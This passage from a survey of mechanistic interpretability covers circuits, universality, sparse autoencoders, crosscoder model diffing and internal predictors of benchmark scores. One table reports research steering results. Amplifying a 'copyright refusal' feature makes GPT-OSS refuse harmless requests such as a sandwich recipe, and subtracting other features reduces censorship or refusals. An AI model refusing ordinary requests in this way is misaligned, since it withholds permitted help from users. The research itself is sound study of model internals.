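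The theory also relates a network's internals to how reliably it answers. Let *m* be the number of different circles, *n* the number of possible answers and δ a required margin per circle. If the spacings are random, the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 95 percent, a network that adds modulo 59 needs six circles, and one that adds modulo 5,900 needs nine. In trained networks, the number of circles grew in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, as expected. A researcher can therefore count the circles to learn something about how clearly the network separates right answers from wrong ones, which the labels "Clock" and "Pizza" don't indicate. But the count is meaningful only once the researcher knows that the network does modular addition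 this way.

Networks trained on modular addition differ in their circuits but share an abstract scheme, so whether universality holds for this task depends on the level of description. Bechtel and Mundale argued that brains, similarly, differ in fine detail but agree in broad outline. The finer description is the useful one for predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong.

### Composing shuffles

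Chughtai and colleagues studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task concerns a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into another and every operation can be undone. Their main example, called *S*₅, consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and must output the single shuffle *ab* that has the same effect as doing both. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing a table with 120 rows and 120 columns. In that paper's version, the network trains on 40 percent of the entries, which leaves 8,640 for the test. The test uses new combinations of shuffles that already appeared in training, so a network that passes must have learned the rule.

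According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks replace each shuffle with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their shuffles. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, which is unrelated to a layer's representation.) To score a candidate answer *c*, the network in effect multiplies the matrices for *a*, *b* and the reverse of *c*, and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. If *c* is correct, its reverse undoes *ab*, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

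Several sets of matrices work for *S*₅. The simplest uses single numbers, +1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, which rules out half of the candidates. The "standard" set uses 4×4 matrices, and the diagonal sum of each matrix is the number of objects that the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The correct answer therefore scores 4 and every other candidate scores at most 2.

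Chughtai and colleagues analyzed one network and found that 119 of its 128 hidden neurons used the standard matrices, seven used the signs, and two were never active. Removing the product of the standard matrices from the hidden layer raised the network's error (its loss) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 it would get by treating all 120 answers as equally likely. Removing the signs raised the loss to only 0.0009.

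Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most learned the signs and the standard set, but some learned other sets, and the number of sets varied between networks. Networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups, all fitted the general algorithm. They concluded that weak universality held in these tasks but strong universality did not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disagreed about the algorithm. They reverse-engineered similar networks that combine shuffles of five or six objects, and found circuits that sort the shuffles into cosets. For example, the shuffles of five objects fall into five sets of 24, according to where they send the object in position 1. If *b* sends that object to position 3, and *a* sends whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then *b* followed by *a* sends it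 to position 5. A network could work out one such fact for each object and combine them into an answer.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a network's outputs. In the simple case, a network could give each candidate one point for every object that the candidate sends to the right place. The correct answer then gets 5 points and any other gets at most 3. This score is always one more than the diagonal sum of the standard matrices, so the explanations differ only in how the neurons arrive at it. Stander and colleagues present the disagreement as a warning that networks are hard to interpret, since two teams studied the same problem and reported different algorithms.

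*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a stricter test: turning an explanation into a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy. The proof can guarantee high accuracy only if the explanation captures enough of the weights. For one example network, the coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent accuracy, which is no guarantee at all, while the paper's own explanation guaranteed 100 percent. This result shows that the coset explanation is too incomplete to support a proof, not that it is false.

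Of these case studies, this one comes closest to replacing a test, because the proof yields an accuracy figure from the weights. However, the network has only 14,400 possible questions, so it is easy to ask them all. Nobody can list every possible question for a language model, but its weights haven't been completely explained either.

### Induction heads

Researchers look for circuits in language models that each carry out one narrow task. Many of these circuits consist of attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads, and each head determines how much information a token receives from each earlier token.

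The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ana Petrov" and later contains "Ana" again. An attention head called the previous-token head adds information to the activations at "Petrov" indicating that the token before it was "Ana". At the second "Ana", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Petrov" and raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next. The circuit can do this even if the name never appeared in training.

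A researcher who claims that two models have "the same" circuit has to specify in what respect the circuits are the same. Trott (2025) distinguishes five such respects in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Each model has a head that attends to the previous token |
| Position | The head is about halfway through each model |
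| Development | The head forms after about two billion tokens of training |
| Relations | The head supplies information to an induction head |
| Configuration | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Induction heads meet the first four. Earlier studies that Trott reviews found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training, always together with a previous-token head. He suggests they recur because they are so useful for predicting the next token, which is what language models learn to do.

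Researchers have linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but they disagree about how directly the heads are involved. Finding an induction head shows that a model has a mechanism for continuing a sequence it has already seen. It is little help in judging which of two models is better, since both small and large models have induction heads.

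Trott compared previous-token heads in two of the five respects, position and development. He used Pythia, a set of open models that researchers can examine at many points in training, and compared nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He calculated the average share of attention each head gave to the preceding token in a collection of English stories. At all four sizes, heads that specialised in attending to the preceding token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, so a researcher who looked only in the layer where one model had the head could miss it in another.

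In the larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak of attention to the previous token. This peak could be used to rank models, unlike the presence of a head, but the ranking would roughly match their sizes, which anyone can look up. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

### Neurons and circuits in larger comparisons

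In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in another over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation.

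Matching single neurons misses any feature that is spread over many neurons, so the models may have much else in common despite the low share. Later studies therefore often compare features found by sparse autoencoders instead. The share also describes only what models from several training runs have in common, so it can't indicate how capable any one of them is.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed whole circuits in the Pythia models, for tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Small and large models tended to use the same algorithms, carried out by the same types of component. This supports weak universality and suggests that researchers can learn something about large models from small ones. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, but circuit size is a poor measure of skill because it could also change considerably during training while the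 algorithm stayed the same.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models had a structural similarity of 52 to 82 percent. These models learned from general text, whereas the earlier studies of modular addition trained tiny networks only on that task. Because 18 to 48 percent of the structure differed, the paper presents the result cautiously and states that calling any circuit universal would take far broader evidence. Circuits for language tasks were more spread out and harder to divide into parts than those for arithmetic.

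*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. Among other things, it measures how much circuitry different languages share within a model. The ranking by amount of sharing was the same in different models, but the amounts themselves, which a comparison of models would use, differed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

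All these comparisons assume that a behaviour has only one circuit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list and check every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour in one network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Some algorithms also fitted more than one part of a network.

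Redundancy is one way this can happen. If a network computes "A and B" in two separate groups of neurons, and the output can rely on either, then each group alone reproduces the behaviour. One researcher may report the first group and another the second, and both groups will pass the usual test. If the researchers had studied two identical networks, they might have concluded that the networks worked differently. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a related result for an abstract kind of machine, showing that identical behaviour can come from structures that are very different even by an approximate standard.

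In language models, the circuit that researchers find also depends on how they phrase the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from variants of one task in one model, which researchers would normally expect to be the same. For each circuit, it took the 5 percent of connections that mattered most, then divided the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number in either. The averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, so two variants shared roughly 46 to 80 percent of their connections.

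Some of these circuits worked poorly on the other variant. The paper measures a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's performance the circuit reproduces on its own. One task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct required the model to keep track of which things belong together. A circuit found with one version of the prompts had a faithfulness of 93 percent on that version, but a circuit found with another version reached only 39 percent there. In the opposite direction the loss was much smaller, from 108 to 96 percent. (Faithfulness can exceed 100 percent if the removed parts were getting in the way.)

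One response is to combine many circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and keeps the components whose share of appearances in those circuits meets a threshold. It applies this method to five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions from the ARC benchmark. The researcher still has to choose the threshold. A component that appears in 60 percent of the circuits is kept if the threshold is 50 percent, but not if it is 80 percent.

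The overlap of 52 to 82 percent between model families is about the same as the overlap between variants of one task within a single model. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different tasks and measures. A similarity of 60 percent between two models could mean that they work differently, or the method might give the same result for one model examined twice. To tell which, a researcher would first have to measure how well circuits from the same model agree when the prompts change.

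Even a perfectly reliable method would not show how well a model performs, because faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model, not with the correct answers. If a model gets half of its additions wrong, a circuit that reproduces all its answers, including the mistakes, is completely faithful. Researchers also usually test the model before looking inside it and choose tasks it already does well, since there must be a behaviour for the circuit to explain.

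## Feature dictionaries learned for several models at once

Researchers who trace circuits by hand can study only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts thousands of features from a layer automatically, so researchers can compare much more of two models. They can train a separate SAE for each model and match the features afterwards, or train one dictionary of features for several models together.

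### Rewriting an activation as a few features

Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so several features share the same neurons. An SAE is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation *x*, a common version calculates

*f* = TopK(ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)) and *x̂* = *b* + Σⱼ *fⱼdⱼ*.

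The weights *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* give one number for each feature. After the ReLU step, TopK keeps only the *k* largest. The remaining numbers *fⱼ* are the code, and they measure how strongly each feature is active. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of the feature directions *dⱼ*, each multiplied by its *fⱼ*. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to bring *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Other SAEs replace TopK with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the code to the training error.

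Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: "animal" (1, 0), "vehicle" (−0.6, 0.8) and "water" (−0.6, −0.8). For the word "ferry", the layer's activation is (−1.8, 0.8). The encoder gives 2 for "vehicle", 1 for "water" and a negative number for "animal", which ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction is 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.8, 0.8). The values of the two neurons are hard to interpret on their own, but the code (0, 2, 1) can be read as a vehicle associated with water. Real reconstructions are approximate, and researchers have to infer each feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most.

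### Matching features after training

Two separately trained dictionaries list their features in arbitrary orders, so researchers must first work out which features correspond. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this.

1. They ran both models on the same 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text and recorded the activations of every feature.
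2. They paired each feature of one model with the feature of the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly.
3. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner.
4. They put each model's feature directions into a table with one row per pair, and compared the two tables using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA).

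These scores compare how two models arrange their features, whereas most similarity scores compare how they arrange their inputs. For example, if the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in one model, the score reflects whether they are also close in the other.

The comparisons included Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, Gemma models from two generations and of different sizes, and two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Middle layers were the most similar. A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, but random pairings scored close to 0. Lan and colleagues compared one late layer of the Llama models and found an SVCCA score of 0.3.

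They also compared groups of features for particular concepts. The table shows SVCCA scores for two pairs of layers, one from the two Pythia models and one from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The shuffled scores come from the same features paired at random.

| Concept | Pythia: matched | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: matched | Gemma: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
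| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma.

These scores describe only the features that survived filtering, typically about 20 percent of the pairs and 7 percent for Llama. They show that two models with features for the same words tend to arrange those features in similar ways. A researcher looking for differences in ability would be more interested in the unmatched features, but those may be missing from the second dictionary rather than from the second model.

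### Dictionaries that differ for the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionary itself contributes to such mismatches. They trained several SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of features with the highest average similarity, once for encoder weights and once for feature directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

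By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK.

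Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. If these dictionaries had come from two different models, a researcher might have concluded that only one model represented such citations. Paulo and Belrose argue that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

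A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), offers a partial explanation. It reports that features found with every seed carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Features found with only some seeds have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but they lie in regions of the activation space that are the same from seed to seed. For example, one dictionary might divide the region for legal citations by country and another by type of court. Comparing whole regions would then be more reliable than comparing single features.

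How well dictionaries from the same model match provides a baseline for judging how different two models are. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) paired each feature with its best match and found a median correlation of 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model and 0.45 for SAEs trained on different models. The low match between models is therefore not only due to the seed, although the 0.77 comes from one pair of SAEs on one model.

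### The crosscoder

A shared dictionary avoids matching altogether. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024, both to find features that span several layers of one model and for model diffing, which means finding what differs inside two models. For model diffing, a crosscoder takes the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes a single code *f* for both. Each feature has one direction in A and another in B:

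*x̂*ᴬ = *b*ᴬ + Σⱼ *fⱼdⱼ*ᴬ and *x̂*ᴮ = *b*ᴮ + Σⱼ *fⱼdⱼ*ᴮ.

If both models represent a feature, reconstructing their activations requires a direction of substantial length in each. If only A represents it, the direction in B should shrink to zero. Researchers can therefore compute A's share of the total length, ‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖ / (‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dⱼ*ᴮ‖). A value near 0.5 suggests that both models represent the feature, while a value near 1 suggests that only A does.

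Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues developed the universal sparse autoencoder for vision models in 2025. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of all the models from that code. A researcher can therefore obtain the code by running only one model, whereas the crosscoder's code depends on both of its models.

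### Features that only seem exclusive

A direction of length zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced two ways that features can wrongly appear exclusive to one model to the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder. The penalty for each feature is *fⱼ*(‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dⱼ*ᴮ‖), so training favours short directions.

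The penalty can make a feature look absent from a model where it is only weaker. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to A's activation and 0.4 to B's, and its code is fixed at 1. For A, training minimises (1 − *d*)² + *d*, where *d* is the length of the feature's decoder vector, and the best length is 0.5. For B, it minimises (0.4 − *d*)² + *d*, and the best length is 0. The feature then appears exclusive to A in the crosscoder, although B has it at 40 percent of the strength.

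The crosscoder can also split a feature that the models share. For example, it may learn two "refusal" features, one with a direction only in model A and one with a direction only in model B. Together, these incur the same penalty as a single shared feature, so training does not favor merging them.

Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a test called Latent Scaling. For a feature that seems exclusive to A, the test finds the scaling factor β that makes the feature's contribution best fit B's actual activations. It then does the same for A and divides B's β by A's. The ratio is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for one equally strong in both models. In the example, β is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B and 1/0.5 = 2 for A, so the ratio is 0.4, which reveals the feature that the crosscoder missed.

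They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. The original crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most showed at least one of the two errors. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features in each batch of texts and has no length penalty, largely avoided both. It listed fewer exclusive features, but more of them were genuine. These included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

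### Comparing models with different architectures

Minder and colleagues compared a model with its chat version, which has the same architecture. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to unrelated models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text that both models had finished processing, and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch.

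An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, they reserved 5 percent for each model and left 90 percent for both. In tests on artificial data with features known to be exclusive to one model, the divided crosscoder found more of these features than an ordinary one, but usually with more false alarms. A feature in a reserved section has no direction in the other model by design, so being in that section is only weak evidence that the feature is exclusive.

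They checked features against behaviour mainly by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. The table shows the main results.

| Feature | Found in | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Both Qwen models | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
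| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Fewer refusals |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Claims to be ChatGPT | Not described |

To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder. They translated the feature's direction with this map, steered each model with its own version of the direction, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 judge how similar the effects were. Every feature in the table received the highest exclusivity score. This is better evidence than the crosscoder alone, but a linear map can fit a direction poorly if it accounts for little variance, so a failed translation doesn't prove that the second model lacks the feature.

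The results also varied between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen five times, with different seeds and different numbers of reserved features. The feature for alignment with the Communist Party appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four, while features for narrower political claims, such as Taiwan's status, appeared less often. Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests.

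The researchers also stress that a feature found in only one model doesn't imply an ability found only in that model. Llama may be able to describe the Chinese government's positions without having a single direction that makes it adopt them. Similarly, when the researchers subtracted the copyright feature, GPT-OSS stopped refusing to reproduce the text but usually made it up, so the feature affected its refusals and not its ability to recite the text.

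### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues built SharedSAE, a dictionary to describe what models have in common. It covers four language models with one to two billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a code, and its own directions for reconstructing the activations from that code.

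During training, the models jointly choose which features are active. If *a*ₘ is the list of feature activations that model *m*'s encoder produces, the chosen features are

*I* = TopK(Σₘ *a*ₘ / ‖*a*ₘ‖).

Dividing by the length ‖*a*ₘ‖ gives the models roughly equal influence, even though their typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand. In half of the training steps, one randomly selected model alone determines which features are used, so that the dictionary can later be used with a single model. Training also requires each model's code, after rescaling, to reconstruct the activations of the other three, which ties each feature to the same content in every model.

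The table shows how much of the variance in the activations each method explained, averaged over the four models. Ognev and colleagues wrote their own versions of the universal SAE and the crosscoder for this comparison.

| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 83.1 percent |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 80.3 percent |
| Universal SAE | 76.0 percent |
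| Crosscoder | 57.4 percent |

SharedSAE performed 96.6 percent as well as the separate SAEs. With a layer's activations replaced by SharedSAE's reconstructions, the models also predicted text almost as well as with the separate SAEs' reconstructions.

To measure how much the models have in common, Ognev and colleagues selected features separately for each model and counted those it used on at least 0.1 percent of 100,000 tokens.

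| Models that used the feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None | 19,190 |

All four models shared about a third of the dictionary, or 79 percent of the features that at least one model used this often. On an average token, the four models had 59 of their 128 features in common, compared with about 3 by chance.

Of the 1,397 features that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did with 100,000 tokens. Another 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold. The researchers then examined the encoders' responses, before any selection, for the 66 features that seemed most likely to be exclusive. Only 24, or 0.07 percent of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those were in Gemma.

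This doesn't mean the models are nearly identical, because the training method rewards shared features. Anything found in only one model may be part of the roughly 20 percent of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The models also use the shared features somewhat differently. When Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 features separately in each model, the four labels agreed for 88 of them. But when they amplified the same feature in two models and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most, the two lists typically shared only about a fifth of their tokens.

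The researchers could add a new model without changing the dictionary by training only an encoder and directions for that model. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original four, the fixed dictionary explained 97 percent as much variance as an SAE trained specially for it. A dictionary of this kind would largely solve the problem of correspondence, because feature 8,319, for example, responds to the word "free" in every model. However, it would not rank the models, and it would have no feature for something that a new model had learned but none of the original four had.

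### From a missing feature to a missing ability

Suppose a crosscoder for models A and B contains a feature that responds to chess notation and has a direction in A but none in B. Before concluding that A can play chess and B can't, a researcher should make the following checks.

1. **Use more text.** Chess is rare in ordinary web pages, so the feature may seem exclusive because the sample contained only a few games. The researcher should run both models on a large collection of chess texts.
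2. **Retrain the dictionary.** If the difference disappears with another seed or a larger dictionary, it came from the crosscoder.
3. **Look for the same feature in B.** Latent Scaling can show whether the training penalty removed a direction that B's activations actually contain.
4. **Look for chess in other forms.** B may spread the information over several features or hold it in another layer. The researcher can train a probe on B's activations at several layers, for example to read off where the pieces stand.
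5. **Change the feature in A.** If removing it doesn't affect A's moves, A's ability to play doesn't depend on it. In steering tests by Ognev and colleagues, features that detected month names or the years in citations never made a model write about those things.
6. **Give both models chess problems.** The researcher should try several prompts and make sure that B isn't simply refusing to play.

The first four checks can show that B has the feature or the information, and the fifth shows whether the feature matters in A. None of these five measures how well either model plays. A might recognise chess notation and still choose illegal moves, while B might play well without any single direction for chess. Only the sixth check, an ordinary benchmark, can establish a difference in ability. The crosscoder helps by identifying chess as something to test. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken did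 not know that the two models in their second comparison differed in refusing copyright requests until they found the feature in GPT-OSS.

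## Predicting benchmark scores from internal measurements

Studying features and circuits can suggest what to test in a model, but not how well the model will do. Researchers can also reduce each model's internals to a single number or a short profile and compare it with benchmark scores. Unlike similarity to a reference model, these measurements don't require choosing a strong model first. They could replace a test only if they predicted new models' scores better than easily found information such as the number of parameters.

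In 2021, Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney made an early attempt to predict networks' accuracy from their weights alone. For each layer's weight matrix *W*, they calculated the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In well-trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues tends to fall off as a power of their size, λ^(−α), and better networks usually had a smaller α. Across hundreds of public models, scores based on α tracked reported accuracy within series of related networks. They also separated well-trained from poorly trained networks better than simpler measures of weight size. The more recent measures below require running the model on inputs, because they describe how it processes them.

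### Counting the dimensions that activations use

If a network learns to discard irrelevant detail during training, its activations should occupy fewer dimensions afterwards. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of this reduction indicates how good a language model is.

They gave a model a sentence and recorded the last layer's activation for each token. They then subtracted the average activation, scaled each result to length 1, and calculated the share of the variance, λ, that lies along each principal component. The effective rank is

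eRank = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The effective rank is 5 if the variance is spread equally over five directions, and lower if it is spread unequally over them. Diff-eRank is the effective rank of the untrained network, with its random starting weights, minus that of the trained one. For a collection of sentences, Wei and colleagues average the sum in the exponent over the sentences before applying the exponential.

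Like CKA, effective rank is barely affected by features with little variance. In the earlier four-input example, effective rank is 2 for model A. It is 1.06 for model C, whose second feature has relatively little variance, and 1 for model D, which lacks that feature.

Wei and colleagues calculated Diff-eRank for five models from the OPT family. The table gives their results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

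| Parameters | OpenBookQA: accuracy | OpenBookQA: Diff-eRank | PIQA: accuracy | PIQA: Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.6 percent | 1.41 | 61.9 percent | 4.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 33.2 percent | 2.14 | 71.4 percent | 6.29 |
| 2.7 billion | 37.0 percent | 2.34 | 73.3 percent | 6.77 |
| 6.7 billion | 36.0 percent | 2.28 | 75.6 percent | 6.95 |
| 13 billion | 36.6 percent | 3.03 | 76.7 percent | 7.27 |

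Diff-eRank and accuracy mostly rose together, and Wei and colleagues found similar trends in two other families, Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM. They didn't fit the measure to any scores, so they didn't divide the models into old ones for fitting and new ones for testing. But these trends are all within families whose models differ mainly in size, and parameter count would show them too.

Width might also raise Diff-eRank directly. The activations for a 50-token sentence can span at most 49 dimensions after centring, and random activations come closer to that limit in a wider layer. A wider model could therefore start with a higher effective rank and show a larger drop, even if its effective rank after training were no lower than a narrow model's.

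Diff-eRank increased with model size only in the last layer. On a set of instruction texts, it rose there from 54 in the smallest OPT model to 90 in the largest, while in the first layer it fell from 73 to 42. The middle layer had no steady trend. Wei and colleagues argue that the last layer is the right choice because it combines the results of all the others. That is reasonable, but someone who had chosen the first layer in advance would have ranked the five models in reverse order.

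### Profiles of confidence and spread

In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) describe each model with three numbers instead of one. They give the model the first 20 to 150 tokens of 100 instruction texts, with no questions to grade. The table shows what they calculate at each length and which value they keep.

| Measure | Formula | Value kept |
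|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | −Σ *p* log *p* / log *V* | Lowest |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ λ log λ) / *K* | Highest |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (*K* · Σ λ²) | Highest |

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Low entropy means the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Entropy depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it is not strictly an internal measurement. The other two measures use the last layer's activations, pooled over all 100 texts. As before, λ is a direction's share of the variance, and *K* is the largest possible number of directions, given the layer's width and the number of tokens. Both measures are near 1 if the variance is spread evenly and near 0 if a few directions dominate.

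Chakraborty and colleagues applied this to eight Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the profiles with published scores on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions). All nine correlations were negative, from about −0.75 to −0.32, so models that were more confident and more compact tended to score higher. The direction matches the results for Diff-eRank.

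Eight models are too few to conclude much more. Only the correlation between entropy and BIG-Bench Hard was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and it would not remain so after the usual correction for nine comparisons. A correlation of −0.75 among eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.10 to −0.95.

Some models with similar scores had very different internal profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on BIG-Bench Hard, but Qwen-3B's activations were much more compact. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as a difference in strategy that the benchmark doesn't measure. It could also mean that compactness has little to do with the ability the benchmark tests.

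The researchers designed two tasks to find out what the profiles indicate. In one, the model reads the ambiguous start of a sentence, such as "She deposited money at the", followed by a hint about a muddy shore, and must choose between a bank branch and a river bank. In the other, it continues a pattern of letters. Models with lower entropy did better on the ambiguous sentences, and models with a lower participation ratio did better on the patterns. The correlation was −0.79 in both cases.

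These correlations are stronger than most of those with the standard benchmarks, but the result for ambiguity is fragile. The task has only 20 distinct items, each used five times. When Chakraborty and colleagues measured entropy on texts of other lengths, the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87. Summarising the results by the lowest effective rank instead of the highest reverses the order of the models. The researchers present the profiles as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement.

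The model utilisation index, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the share of a model's neurons, or of its sparse autoencoder features, that the model uses while working through a set of tasks. Cao and colleagues found that performance tended to be higher where the index was lower, in a roughly logarithmic relationship, and suggested that a more capable model needs less of its capacity for the same work. The index also depends on model size. If two models each use 1,000 neurons for a task, the index is 1 percent for a model with 100,000 neurons and 0.25 percent for one with 400,000. The index can supplement a benchmark score but not replace it, because a model that barely processes a problem may also use few neurons.

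### Which words an answer depends on

*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores from a much more detailed profile, which records how strongly each word of a question affects each possible answer. For example, two models asked "Which bird cannot fly?" may both choose "penguin" over "eagle", one because of the word "cannot" and the other because it associates "bird" with "penguin". Only the first is likely to change its answer if the question becomes "Which bird can fly?"

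To measure this dependence, Wang and colleagues calculate an attribution for every token *t* in the question and every option *c*:

*a*(*t*, *c*) = ⟨*e*ₜ, ∇*S*_c⟩.

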